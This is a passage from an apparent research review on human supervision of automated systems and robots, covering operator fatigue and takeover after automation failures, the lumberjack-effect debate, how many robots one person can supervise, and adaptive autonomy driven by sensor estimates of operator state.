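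In an earlier experiment, a little fatigue seemed to help people take over. That result didn't replicate, so it no longer counts against the idea that fatigue harms takeover. But the new experiment doesn't show that fatigue slows people down, because it found no significant effect on response time in either direction. The evidence for harm is now the new link between fatigue and missed conflicts. That link also needs replicating before we rely on it, since two earlier results from the same laboratory and task have already failed to replicate.

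The earlier trust result had supported the idea that fatigue might do harm by leading supervisors to rely on the automation, stop checking it and respond late when it fails. This explanation is weaker without the link between trust and slow responses. In the new experiment, students even resolved more missed conflicts when their trust was higher than usual. The researchers suggest that trust may have risen as students learned to predict the automation's mistakes, in which case it would reflect understanding rather than carelessness.

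The two experiments may also have tested different ranges of fatigue. In 2025, the students first spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft, and they reported more fatigue and workload during the main task than the earlier group. If a slight increase in fatigue helps only people who are hardly tired, the second experiment may have had too few of them. The researchers consider this possible, but they doubt that the extra hour itself explains the difference, because overall speed and accuracy were about the same in both experiments.

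Response times can also mislead because they exist only for conflicts that someone resolved. Suppose a rested student resolves four missed conflicts in 20, 25, 30 and 65 seconds, an average of 35. A tired student resolves the first three just as quickly but never notices the fourth. The tired student's average of 25 seconds looks better, although that student did worse. This might explain part of the earlier result, and is a good reason to report response times together with the number of conflicts left unresolved.

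### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers believe that more automation improves performance while it works and makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. It covered workload but not fatigue.

For each experiment, the team ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared that ranking with the ranking of the results. A score of 1 means the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 means they were reversed. The average score was 0.51 for routine performance (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed (nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), as did workload (−0.24). Because the scores compare rankings, they show how consistently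 performance got worse but not by how much.

The pattern looked much stronger when the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The score for routine performance rose to 0.68, and the score for performance after a failure dropped to −0.90. However, the −0.90 comes from just two experiments, both by members of the team that did the meta-analysis. One of Griffiths and colleagues' two versions analysed information and the other chose what to do. Their results partly support the claim, since responses were slower with the version that chose, but misses did not differ significantly.

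One experiment in the meta-analysis used a simulated space robot arm. Li, Wickens and colleagues later published it as *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness got worse. The experiment contributed nothing to the average for performance after a failure, so the best-known evidence for the trade-off provides very little information about taking over from a robot.

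Most of the 18 experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported on licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full nuclear power plant simulator. More automation didn't significantly harm their performance after a failure or reduce their workload, and their situation awareness improved. In an earlier exchange with the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple experiments.

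Three members of the meta-analysis team and a colleague disputed the nuclear results in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues). They pointed out that the automation, a computer system that guided crews through procedures, never failed. The crews were dealing with a plant valve that had failed to close. A working computer system might well help with a broken valve, and might help more if it did more of the work.

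They also objected that situation awareness was measured by asking crews how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have been too small to detect a real loss of performance.

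Their last objection was that Jamieson and Skraaning hadn't measured routine performance, so they couldn't show whether it improved as performance after failures got worse. The 2025 air traffic experiment didn't test the whole trade-off either, because it didn't measure students' situation awareness or how well they detected conflicts while the automation was working.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion that designers lack evidence for the effect in complex work. Other researchers, including Johnson (2025), still present the trade-off as established. Johnson cites the meta-analysis as evidence.

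The objection about the valve is the most serious, because the two sides were partly studying different events. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson themselves argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad, and that this limits what models of human performance can explain. The nuclear experiment still shows that extra automation needn't hurt experienced people when something else breaks, but not how they would cope if the assistant itself gave them wrong instructions.

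A robot supervisor may face a jammed track, where the software correctly reports that the robot has stopped, or a misread map, where the software sends the robot the wrong way without warning. More automation could help with the jam but make the wrong turn harder to catch. Experimenters could test this by staging both failures with the same robot at two levels of autonomy, early and late in a long shift, and recording when the supervisor first looks at the problem and when they act.

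## Does more autonomy improve team performance, and how many robots can one person supervise?

More autonomy usually improves a team's performance, but only up to a point. In two simulator experiments that compared several levels of autonomy, the highest level brought no clear gain over the one below it, and in one of them people corrected fewer of the machines' mistakes at the highest level. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can work alone and how long the person takes to help it. By this calculation, a tired operator who takes longer to help each robot should manage fewer, but none of the experiments in this section measured fatigue.

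### Search missions with and without an operator's help

The Subterranean Challenge was a competition run by DARPA, a US military research agency. Teams sent robots underground to find objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins that stood in for survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, first reviewed four one-hour practice runs in caves by CSIRO's team. The operators had driven robots by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours, which raised the question of how much the robots needed them.

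The researchers then ran 12 half-hour outdoor missions at a test site in Brisbane, usually with three robots, some on tracks and some on legs. In six missions, the operator could steer a robot, give it a destination or mark areas to search first. In the other six, the operator started the robots and then had to leave them alone. The robots still needed a person in those missions, because their detectors raised many false alarms and the operator had to check each find before it counted. Safety staff walked behind the robots and could stop them.

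Each course contained 16 objects. The table gives the number found within the half hour, counted from the researchers' lists for each mission.

| | With operator's help | Robots left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
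| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

The paper gives the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out. Either way, teams with an operator helping found more, but most of the difference comes from one pair of missions. On course 2, a new obstacle left a narrow gap, and in one mission the robots didn't move on to exploring the ground beyond it. The operator thought a few seconds of steering or a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. Without that pair of missions, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80.

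The operator's help therefore made little difference on most runs and a large difference on one, so it is hard to tell from average scores whether a robot team needs a supervisor. A company that tested only on open ground might conclude that it doesn't, then lose half of its results the first time the robots have trouble getting through a doorway.

With help, the teams also found the first object sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average compared with 3 minutes 2 seconds, and covered about 11% more ground. They had two safety stops with help and three without, too few to compare. But operators took longer to look at a new find when they were also directing robots, at 1 minute 43 seconds on average compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they had only finds to check. Practice could explain some of this gap, since every operator did the mission with help first and then watched the robots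 search the same course for the same objects.

Operators spent very little time steering robots by hand. Robinson and colleagues report an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds per mission. They give this as 7.6% of mission time, although it is 6.8% of 30 minutes, and elsewhere they put teleoperation at 1.25%. For about 70% of the time, the robots worked autonomously on tasks the operator had assigned or prioritized.

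The operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could help, even though their involvement was light. However, all of these ratings came from just two men in their late thirties, each with about 100 hours of experience on the system. Each rated six missions, which is good evidence about these two men, but the result is weak evidence about other operators. The fixed order may also have affected the ratings, because a second run over a familiar course may feel easier whatever the operator has to do.

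In interviews, one operator called the hands-off missions less stressful but more frustrating, because he could "just sit back and watch robots" but wanted to help them. He also said he worried less because safety staff were following the robots, a reassurance that a lone supervisor wouldn't have. On another day, he thought a bad mood after trouble with the robots might have made him step in more often. If mood can change how often an expert intervenes, fatigue might too, but the researchers didn't ask how tired the operators were.

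Both operators were more willing to leave the robots alone after watching them make choices that looked wrong but turned out well. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over and rolled them over. Having operators watch a few missions without touching the controls may be a simple way to teach them when their help is unnecessary. The training would also have to include missions like the one on course 2, or operators would learn to step in too rarely.

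### RoboLeader and the convoy

*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested three levels of autonomy in a US Army simulator. Thirty people from the Orlando area each commanded a convoy of their own vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. They had to keep the three at the right distances from one another and change the route when a fire, a roadblock or an intelligence report required it. Throughout, they also watched camera pictures from all around their vehicle and clicked on any armed civilians or vehicles.

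A software agent called RoboLeader helped with the convoy. It did nothing at the lowest level, and at the middle level it kept the vehicles properly spaced. At the highest level it also suggested new routes, which the participant could accept or change. Participants had no help spotting threats at any level, so the experiment tested whether automating one job frees a person to do another. Everyone completed one mission of roughly 25 to 40 minutes at each level, and the researchers balanced the order of the levels across participants.

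| | No help | Spacing | Spacing and routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False alarms per mission | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation-awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| NASA-TLX (0 to 100) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Share of time looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |
| Share of time looking at the main forward view | 26.3% | 36.0% | 35.8% |

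People found significantly more threats with either kind of help than without it, but adding help with routes to help with spacing didn't increase the number they found. Situation awareness didn't differ significantly. Workload fell with each increase in autonomy, so if the researchers had used only the workload questionnaire, they would have concluded that the highest level was clearly the best.

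The eye-tracking data may explain why the second step added so little. When RoboLeader took over the spacing, people spent about half as much of their time looking at the map and more looking at the cameras, where the threats were. When it also took over route planning, their time on the map hardly changed. Automation can only improve a person's other work if it frees attention for that work, and route changes were probably too rare to take much attention.

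The effect of the help also differed between people. Wright and colleagues tested participants' spatial ability by having them compare rotated cubes and work out directions from an imagined position. Those in the upper half on the directions test found the most threats with spacing help alone. When route help was added, they found only about as many as the lower half, though still more than with no help. The lower half improved a little with each added form of help.

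Wright and colleagues suggest that the highest level left spatially skilled people with too little to hold their attention. The evidence for this is limited. The overall pattern was significant (p = 0.030), but they don't report a test of the drop itself, and nothing similar appeared when they divided people by the cube test (p = 0.88). Neither the number nor the length of fixations on the screen differed significantly with either kind of spatial ability, though a difference might have appeared if spatially skilled people had stopped looking properly.

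The result for people of lower spatial ability seems more useful. Without help, the lower half on the directions test answered 57.4% of the situation-awareness questions correctly, compared with 84.0% for the upper half. RoboLeader nearly closed that gap, so this kind of help may benefit employers more if they can't choose operators by spatial ability.

The experiment measured workload, not fatigue. People's pupils were smaller at the higher levels, which could mean the work was easier or less interesting. Wright and colleagues suggest boredom as a possible reason for the last fall in workload ratings. If people were bored, low ratings after half an hour would be as much an early sign of passive fatigue as a benefit, but the missions were too short to tell.

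### Who makes the decision?

RoboLeader took over jobs that surrounded the participant's main task, whereas the automation in *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022) took over the main task itself, one step at a time. Participants worked with four simulated drones that flew themselves over a desert town and photographed people. Each photograph had to be labelled enemy, friendly or neutral. At the end of the mission, participants used the map of labelled targets to choose a safe route for a convoy.

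The experiment compared four arrangements:

- **Manual:** the drone took the photograph and the participant chose the label.
- **Advice:** the drone suggested a label, but the participant still had to select one.
- **Consent:** the drone filled in the label and the participant confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto:** the drone labelled the target and filed it, and the participant could go back and change it.

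In each five-minute mission, the drones photographed 24 of the 26 targets and, except in the manual arrangement, labelled two of those 24 incorrectly. Participants knew that the drones were right about nine times in ten.

People identified significantly more targets correctly with consent and veto than with manual or advice. They also reported lower workload on NASA-TLX and less distress on a stress questionnaire. Advice was no better than manual on any of these measures. Participants said they still had to study every picture, much as the sonar analysts had to judge every circle their aid drew.

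The good accuracy scores with veto should be interpreted cautiously because they combine what the person contributed with what the drones would have achieved anyway. A participant who did nothing would have finished with 22 of the 24 photographed targets labelled correctly with veto, compared with none in the manual arrangement. Manual work also required a decision every 12 or 13 seconds.

The drones' mistakes show more clearly what the person contributed. People left a larger share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected as the drones decided more, and that share was highest under veto. People also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed under veto than in any other arrangement. Trust ratings hardly differed between the four arrangements, so it isn't clear that people checked less because they trusted the drones more. They may have done so because nothing required them to open the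 pictures.

The researchers recommend consent because people using it had a low workload and corrected mistakes better. This is plausible, but consent and veto didn't differ significantly in accuracy, workload or distress. Route choices don't settle the question either. Of 41 people, four chose a wrong route with manual, none with advice, one with consent and two with veto, so a couple of unlucky guesses could change the order. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of extra photographs were far from the average. Some of them may have relied on the drones unusually heavily or unusually little, and these are the people designers most need to know about.

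Five minutes was too short for monitoring to fatigue anyone. Over a full shift, fatigue could strengthen or weaken the case for consent over veto. Consent requires an action for every target, which might keep operators involved, but they might also start to confirm labels without looking. The students who supervised drones for two hours in Wohleber and colleagues' experiment also confirmed or changed a computer's answers, and they left more images unanswered as the mission went on. Under veto, a target that nobody looks at still gets a label, which is right most of the time, so consent is safer only while the operator keeps up.

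### Calculating fan-out

Autonomy also matters because it lets one person operate more robots. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, describe a simple formula for the number, developed by the computer scientist D. R. Olsen:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time ÷ interaction time.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. It comes from Crandall and colleagues' curve of a robot's performance against time without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring the robot back to a level at which it can be left again. The 1 in the formula is the robot the operator is currently helping, and the fraction is the number of other robots the operator can help before the first one needs attention again.

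Suppose each robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. The fan-out is 1 + 90 ÷ 30 = 4. Helping all four robots in turn takes two minutes, so the operator gets back to the first just as it needs help again. If the operator is tired and needs 45 seconds for each robot, the fan-out drops to 1 + 90 ÷ 45 = 3. If the tired operator keeps all four robots, a round takes three minutes and each robot spends 45 seconds of it waiting. These numbers are illustrative. None of the experiments described here measured how much fatigue lengthens interaction time.

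The formula assumes an ideal operator. It leaves out at least three factors that would reduce how many robots one person can supervise in practice, and fatigue could make each of them worse.

The formula uses average times and assumes that robots need help one at a time. Real robots get stuck at random, so when two need help at once, one has to wait. Even a rested operator with four robots would leave some of them idle.

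An operator who switches to another robot has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If this takes 10 seconds, each robot takes up 40 seconds of the operator's time instead of 30 in every two-minute round, so the operator can manage three robots instead of four.

Whetten and colleagues point out that the ideal operator never gets distracted. An operator with four robots has no spare time, so if their mind wanders for 30 seconds, all four robots wait an extra 30 seconds and the team loses two minutes of robot time. With three robots, the operator has 30 spare seconds in each round, and a lapse within those seconds doesn't delay any robot.

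Whetten and colleagues note that other researchers have extended the formula to include waiting and switching. Lapses in attention are harder to include because they don't happen at a steady rate, and supervisors of very autonomous robots have long quiet periods in which attention can drift. The formula is most optimistic for these robots. A robot that can work alone for an hour and needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 61, but that figure assumes the operator will notice when the hour is up.

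The result also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. If a manager tolerates a robot standing still for a while, neglect time and fan-out both go up, although the robots do less work. Published figures vary widely for this and other reasons. Whetten and colleagues cite work in which two or three people operated a single robot and other work in which one person operated 12 to 16.

They also argue against aiming for the largest possible number of robots. In their computer simulation, each robot needed attention for a tenth of the time, which gives a fan-out of 10. The team did best when the operator used half of this capacity, because the operator could spend the spare time improving the performance of robots that were still doing acceptably. Two operators with five robots each also outperformed one operator with ten, even after the researchers took off 20% to account for communication.

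How much better they did depends on the model's assumptions. With the settings printed in the paper, a fully loaded operator leaves each robot at a tenth of its best possible performance, so spare attention can help a lot. Robots that already work well would gain much less. The simulation probably understates the benefit of spare capacity, though, because it leaves out errors and losses from switching attention, which hurt an overloaded operator most.

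An employer could get a more realistic estimate of how many robots one operator can supervise by timing how long operators take to help each robot at the start and end of a normal shift, and using the longer time. An operator who can manage four robots at the start of a shift but only three by the end should have three throughout, unless someone else can take over the fourth.

### Why two operators don't do twice as much

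Whetten and colleagues tested whether adding a second person helps when one person can't handle all the robots. Of their 48 participants, 16 worked alone and 32 worked in pairs. Each individual or pair searched a simulated town for bombs with six robots that needed close control. Half of the individuals and half of the pairs also used eight other robots, which were more automated, to clear mines. Partners saw the same map and could send each other typed messages, but nobody told them how to divide the work.

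In the first 20 minutes of the task with bombs only, people working alone found an average of five bombs and pairs found about seven. When the task also included mines, people working alone cleared 28 mines and pairs cleared 30.5. A second person therefore increased bombs found by roughly 40% and mines cleared by 9%, although the groups were small and the difference in bombs found per person wasn't significant (p = 0.192).

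Whetten and colleagues give two reasons, task saturation and task diffusion. Task saturation means extra robots stop being useful because there isn't enough separate work for them. There were only five buildings to search, so a sixth or seventh active robot would have added little. One search-mission operator similarly put the limit at four robots for half an hour, unless the course were much bigger. Task diffusion means the work becomes harder and less valuable as it goes on. Most of the mines lay near building entrances, and once people had cleared those, the rest were scattered and slow to find.

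Pairs cleared more mines when one partner concentrated on them. The correlation with this specialisation was very strong (0.89), but it comes from only eight pairs. Specialisation made no difference to the number of bombs found. Pairs who were good at the task may have found it easier to divide the work, so the correlation doesn't show that assigning roles would help.

The second operator did make the work easier. In the task with mines, people in pairs rated mental activity 36% lower and time pressure 27% lower than people working alone, and they answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander. Each person in a pair also actively controlled over a third fewer robots. The pairs had spare capacity but little use for it in this task.

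A second person also spends some of their capacity on coordination. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) studied eight pairs in a simulated nuclear power plant. One partner drove a ground robot with an arm, and the other flew a drone with a radiation sensor. They had to find and shut off a radiation source, then bring a dummy to safety, which neither robot could do alone.

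Every pair did the mission in three arrangements, in random order. In one, they sat together and shared a display that showed both robots' cameras and three fixed cameras. In another, they used the same display while apart. In the third, they sat together but each saw only their own robot's camera.

| | Together, shared display | Apart, shared display | Together, separate displays |
|---|---|---|---|
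| Time to finish | 293 s | 352 s | 385 s |
| Collisions | 0.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Delay in handing work to the partner | 6.6 s | 11.8 s | 17.3 s |
| Situation-awareness questions answered correctly | 91.1% | 80.0% | 69.3% |
| Words spoken | 158 | 250 | 299 |
| NASA-TLX | 38.2 | 57.7 | 42.0 |

Pairs who were apart or had separate displays had to talk more to do the same job, were slower, and hit more things. In terms of fan-out, talking and waiting for a partner add to the time each robot takes up. Being apart raised workload by about half, while separate displays had no significant effect on it, even though they slowed the mission by more than a minute and a half. Partners who sit together may find the work comfortable even when each sees only part of the information.

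Kenan and colleagues didn't test one person operating both robots, so their experiment shows how much poor coordination hurts performance, but not whether two people are better than one. The missions also lasted only five or six minutes, and the participants weren't professional operators.

Neither experiment with pairs measured fatigue, but Whetten and colleagues' pairs had spare capacity. This suggests that on a task where more active control wouldn't help, one partner could watch all the robots for a few minutes while the other rests. The arrangement would work only if one person can handle all of them for that long and both partners can see enough of each other's robots to take over without a long explanation.

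## Can a robot adapt its autonomy to the operator's state?

Researchers have built systems that change the level of autonomy when sensors suggest that the operator is struggling or losing focus, but none of the studies reviewed here shows that such a system reduces measured fatigue over a working session. The most encouraging result comes from air traffic controllers, whose brain activity suggested that they stayed more alert when the software sometimes gave them work back. But the detectors are often wrong about the operator's state, and a change of control can be demanding even when it comes at the right time.

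### From a signal to a change of control

Adaptive autonomy works as a loop. Suppose an operator is driving a robot around a warehouse by joystick. An eye tracker and a chest sensor record the operator's gaze and heartbeat, and software uses the recordings to estimate the chance that the operator is fatigued, say 70%. The software then applies a rule to set the robot's level of autonomy. If the level goes up, the robot announces the change and takes over the driving. After a few minutes, the software checks whether the operator has recovered and should resume driving.

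*Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) lists several possible triggers for changing a robot's autonomy: an event in the mission, a drop in the operator's performance, a physiological signal, a model that predicts when people will struggle, or a mixture of these. A problem can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to show in the operator's performance. Physiological signals respond faster, but in 2007 nobody had reliably shown that they would work in rugged field conditions.

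The same paper reports an experiment in which people supervised a drone and a ground vehicle while watching a map for changes. With fixed help, the software took over identifying targets regardless of how well the person was doing. With adaptive help, it took over only if the person was noticing fewer than half of the changes. Both kinds of help lowered workload compared with no help, and people noticed more changes with adaptive help than with fixed help. The results cover workload and situation awareness but not fatigue.

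Fatigue makes it harder to choose a level of autonomy, because an operator with active fatigue needs less to do, while one with passive fatigue may need more. A detector that outputs only "fatigued" is therefore not enough to decide whether the robot should do more or less.

Designers also have to decide whether the software or the operator controls changes in the robot's autonomy. Changes the software makes by itself may surprise the operator, but leaving the decision to the operator adds to their work. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that the software could ask for permission, or announce a change and make it unless the operator objects.

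### How often would control move needlessly?

Suppose a fatigue detector checks an operator 100 times during a shift, and the operator is fatigued at 10 of those checks. The detector raises an alarm at 80% of those 10 checks and at 10% of the other 90. It therefore catches fatigue 8 times, misses it twice and raises 9 false alarms. It is right at 89 of the 100 checks, but if every alarm transfers control to the robot, 9 of the 17 transfers are unnecessary.

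An alarm in this example has a 47% chance of being right (8 ÷ 17). Whether the robot should act on it depends on what a takeover gains and costs. Suppose a takeover saves 60 seconds of mistakes and delays when the operator is fatigued and wastes 30 seconds when the operator is fine. On average, acting on the alarm saves 0.47 × 60 − 0.53 × 30, or about 12 seconds. More generally, the robot should take over if

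chance that the alarm is right > cost ÷ (cost + benefit).

Here the threshold is 30 ÷ (30 + 60), or one third, so 47% is enough to justify a takeover. Early in the shift, the operator might be fatigued at only 2 checks in 100. The same detector would then catch 1.6 of them on average and raise 9.8 false alarms, so an alarm would have only a 14% chance of being right. The robot should ignore it, even though the same sensor readings would justify a takeover later.

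Waiting for two alarms in a row would help if the detector's errors were independent. The false-alarm rate would fall from 10% to 1%, although the detection rate would also fall, from 80% to 64%. But errors often persist. A detector that treats a fast heartbeat as a sign of trouble may raise repeated false alarms for an operator whose heart always beats fast.

### Predicting the score of a firefighting mission

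*Towards Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Interaction* (Chanel, Roy and colleagues, 2020) tested how much sensors can reveal about an operator's performance. Eighteen engineering students worked with a simulated robot to put out burning trees while keeping a leaking water tank filled and watching the robot's battery and temperature. In autonomous mode, the robot drove and put out fires by itself. In manual mode, the student did both with the keyboard. Every ten seconds, the mode had a 50% chance of changing, regardless of how the student was doing. Each student did four missions of up to ten minutes.

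The researchers recorded heart rate and heart rate variability, and compared them with readings from a minute of rest before each mission. They also counted how often the student's eyes settled on each of five parts of the screen, and how many keystrokes and clicks the student used for driving and for the tank. They split the 72 missions into high-scoring and low-scoring halves, then trained software to classify a mission as high-scoring or low-scoring from ten seconds of data.

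The best software reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. This is the average of its accuracy on high-scoring and low-scoring missions, so guessing would give 50%. The best result fell to 72% without the keystrokes and clicks, to 68% without the eye data, and to 68% without the heart data. The eye and heart data therefore each added information that the other measures didn't provide.

If a fatigue detector were right 74% of the time for both fatigued and alert operators, it would raise about 7 correct alarms and 23 false ones in the example of 100 checks. An alarm would have a 24% chance of being right, and the robot would do more harm than good by taking over.

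Chanel and colleagues didn't detect fatigue, however. Sleepiness ratings didn't change significantly between the start and end of the experiment, and the researchers had kept the missions short partly to avoid fatigue. Scores also depend on skill, so a system that treated a low predicted score as fatigue might give a rested beginner a break instead of practice, and miss fatigue in an expert who still scored well.

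Even as a measure of how well the software predicts performance, 74% may be too high. The researchers tested the software on data it hadn't trained on, but they don't mention keeping each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set. If one mission supplied data for both, the software could have learned to recognise the person or the mission instead of general signs of poor performance. The software also used data from throughout each mission, so some of its correct answers may have come after things had gone wrong.

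In low-scoring missions, the robot put out more fires in autonomous mode than the student did in manual mode, while in high-scoring missions the student put out more. The researchers suggest giving more autonomy to robots whose operators are struggling and leaving control with operators who are doing well. Grouping the missions by score explains part of this pattern, because fires put out by hand count towards the score. But skill is still a plausible reason to adapt a robot's autonomy, and a designer could measure it without sensors.

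The mode changes also confused people. In low-scoring missions, students pressed the driving keys more often than in high-scoring ones while the robot was driving itself, and less often when they had control. Changes at random intervals are harder to follow than sensible ones, but any change may be hard to follow if the operator doesn't know why the robot took over.

### When either the person or the software can switch

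Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, monitored the robot's progress instead of the operator's body. A planning program calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal if nothing is in the way. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, and smooths it:

new average = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous average.

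The smoothing prevents a brief pause from causing a switch. The error for a stopped robot is at most 0.1 metres per second. If the average error starts at zero and the robot stays still, the average passes 0.07, the threshold for a large error, at the 20th reading. Control then switches from the person to the autonomous driving program, or vice versa. The software makes an exception when the robot is reversing, because the driver may be backing out of a corner.

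In a simulated maze, 16 people drove the robot to the far end and back. At some points, they also had to compare pictures of rotated objects, which took their attention off the driving. At others, the researchers added noise to the robot's sensor to make autonomous driving worse. In some runs, only the software could switch between manual and autonomous driving, and in others both the person and the software could. The researchers compared these with earlier runs in which only the person could switch.

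They then tested a physical robot with 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before. The robot searched a university building for soft toys that stood in for disaster victims, and the operator used a floor plan to mark what they found. The table shows the averages for both experiments, with a dash where there is no figure to compare.

| | Teleoperation | Person switches | Software switches | Either switches |
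|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | – | 419 s | 392 s | 374 s |
| Simulation: NASA-TLX | – | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Simulation: switches per run | – | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| Physical robot: time | 366 s | 328 s | – | 350 s |
| Physical robot: NASA-TLX | 38.9 | 25.9 | – | 29.9 |
| Physical robot: switches per run | – | 9.1 | – | 15.1 |

In the simulation, people were faster and reported less workload when the software could switch too. But the same participants had completed the runs without software switching seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When either could switch, the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. So few switches probably didn't save 44 seconds by themselves, but knowing that the software would step in may have helped people concentrate on the pictures. One participant said, "even if I completely neglect the robot,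 at least it will do something meaningful".

The experiment with the physical robot was a fairer comparison because everyone tried all three arrangements in a balanced order. People were significantly faster when they could switch autonomy levels themselves than when they used teleoperation. When the software could also switch levels, their times didn't differ significantly from those in either of the other arrangements.

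Chiou and colleagues think conflicts over control cancelled out the benefit. Some people drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or were slow to get through a narrow gap. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving, and the person then took control back. The software made 3.4 switches per run, so if people reversed every one, that would account for 6.8 switches, close to the six extra in this arrangement.

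Runs in which the software made more switches also took longer (correlation 0.68). The conflicts may have slowed people down, but slow drivers would also have triggered more switches. Both experiments measured workload, not fatigue. The software can't distinguish a robot that is standing still because its operator is exhausted from one whose operator is reading a sign.

### Assistance triggered by emotion

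*Affective Shared Autonomy* describes a system that tries to avoid this problem by estimating how the operator feels. It calculates the probability of each of seven states from face video, heart signals and arm movements. It then adds up the probabilities of fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness, and offers help if the total stays above a threshold for one second and enough time has passed since it last helped.

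Suppose the threshold is 0.6, and the software puts fatigue at 0.15, frustration at 0.30, stress at 0.15 and sadness at 0.05. The total is 0.65, so help begins even though the operator probably isn't fatigued. One robot arm then moves to its target by itself while the operator keeps control of the other. The loop doesn't check whether the help has worked, so the help continues even if the operator becomes calmer, and ends only when the task is over, something goes wrong or somebody stops it.

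The researchers divided 30 people into three groups, which had no assistance, fixed assistance that depended on the geometry of the task, or emotion-adaptive assistance. Participants put blocks in a cup, then test tubes in a rack, and finally a block into a tube held by the other arm. They did each task three times in a visit of about 90 minutes. After each task, they watched recordings and labelled how they had felt at moments the software had picked out. The table shows group averages.

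| | Manual | Fixed assistance | Emotion-adaptive assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused or happy | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Neutral | 29.9% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| Fatigued, frustrated, stressed or sad | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Mental workload, first task (0 to 10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Mental workload, second task (0 to 10) | 7.4 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Share of second task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |

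*Affective Shared Autonomy* reports that adaptive assistance increased "productive" (focused or happy) states by up to 39.7% relative to the manual group, from 56.7% to 79.2%, or 22.5 percentage points. The comparison with fixed assistance is a better test of adaptation, and it showed a difference of only 7.8 points. Negative states were slightly more common with adaptive than with fixed assistance, and the adaptive group completed the least of the second task, which was the hardest.

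These comparisons are descriptive. With ten different people in each group, a few unusually skilled or cheerful participants could have produced differences this large.

Participants also rated their physical fatigue in the questionnaire. Few other experiments on adaptive autonomy have included any questions about fatigue. On the first task, the median rating was higher in both assisted groups than in the manual group. The researchers suggest that people tensed their muscles against handles that moved by themselves, until they got used to the assistance. Participants filled in the questionnaire after finishing all three tasks, so they rated the first task from memory. The ratings don't show how fatigue built up during the visit, but they provide no evidence that assistance prevented it.

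In the adaptive group, the software also identified the participant's emotional state correctly in only about 26% of 5,107 samples. Operators were focused most of the time, so a program that always output "focused" would probably have done better. The trigger may have been more accurate, because it only has to separate negative states from the others, which is easier than telling all seven apart. But if help often came at the wrong moments, the experiment tested a different schedule of assistance rather than assistance matched to how people felt.

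### The cost of switching

Even a well-timed change of control takes some effort. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, studied this effort in 40 people doing several tasks at once in a desktop simulation. For 20 minutes, they kept a marker on target with a joystick, monitored gauges, managed fuel and answered radio calls. The joystick task switched between manual and automatic every five minutes, regardless of the person's state.

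Pupils tend to widen with mental effort. In this experiment, they were wider in the 5, 15 and 30 seconds after a switch than in the same length of time before it. The difference was not significant when the periods compared were 60 seconds long. Rowan concludes that a switch can raise workload for up to 30 seconds, even when it gives the person less to do.

How long the rise in effort lasted is uncertain, because averaging over a minute could hide a difference that lasted for only part of it. The 20 minutes also combined easy and hard periods with manual and automatic control, so at least one of the three switches must have come with a change in how busy the person was. The experiment shows a short rise in effort, but no significant change in performance around the switches. It doesn't show that fatigue rose.

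Fifteen of the 40 people didn't immediately notice that the joystick task had become automatic, despite training and six different cues. Participants in *Affective Shared Autonomy* also missed on-screen messages about fixed assistance because they were concentrating on the camera feed. Adding more messages may not help if they appear where a busy operator isn't looking.

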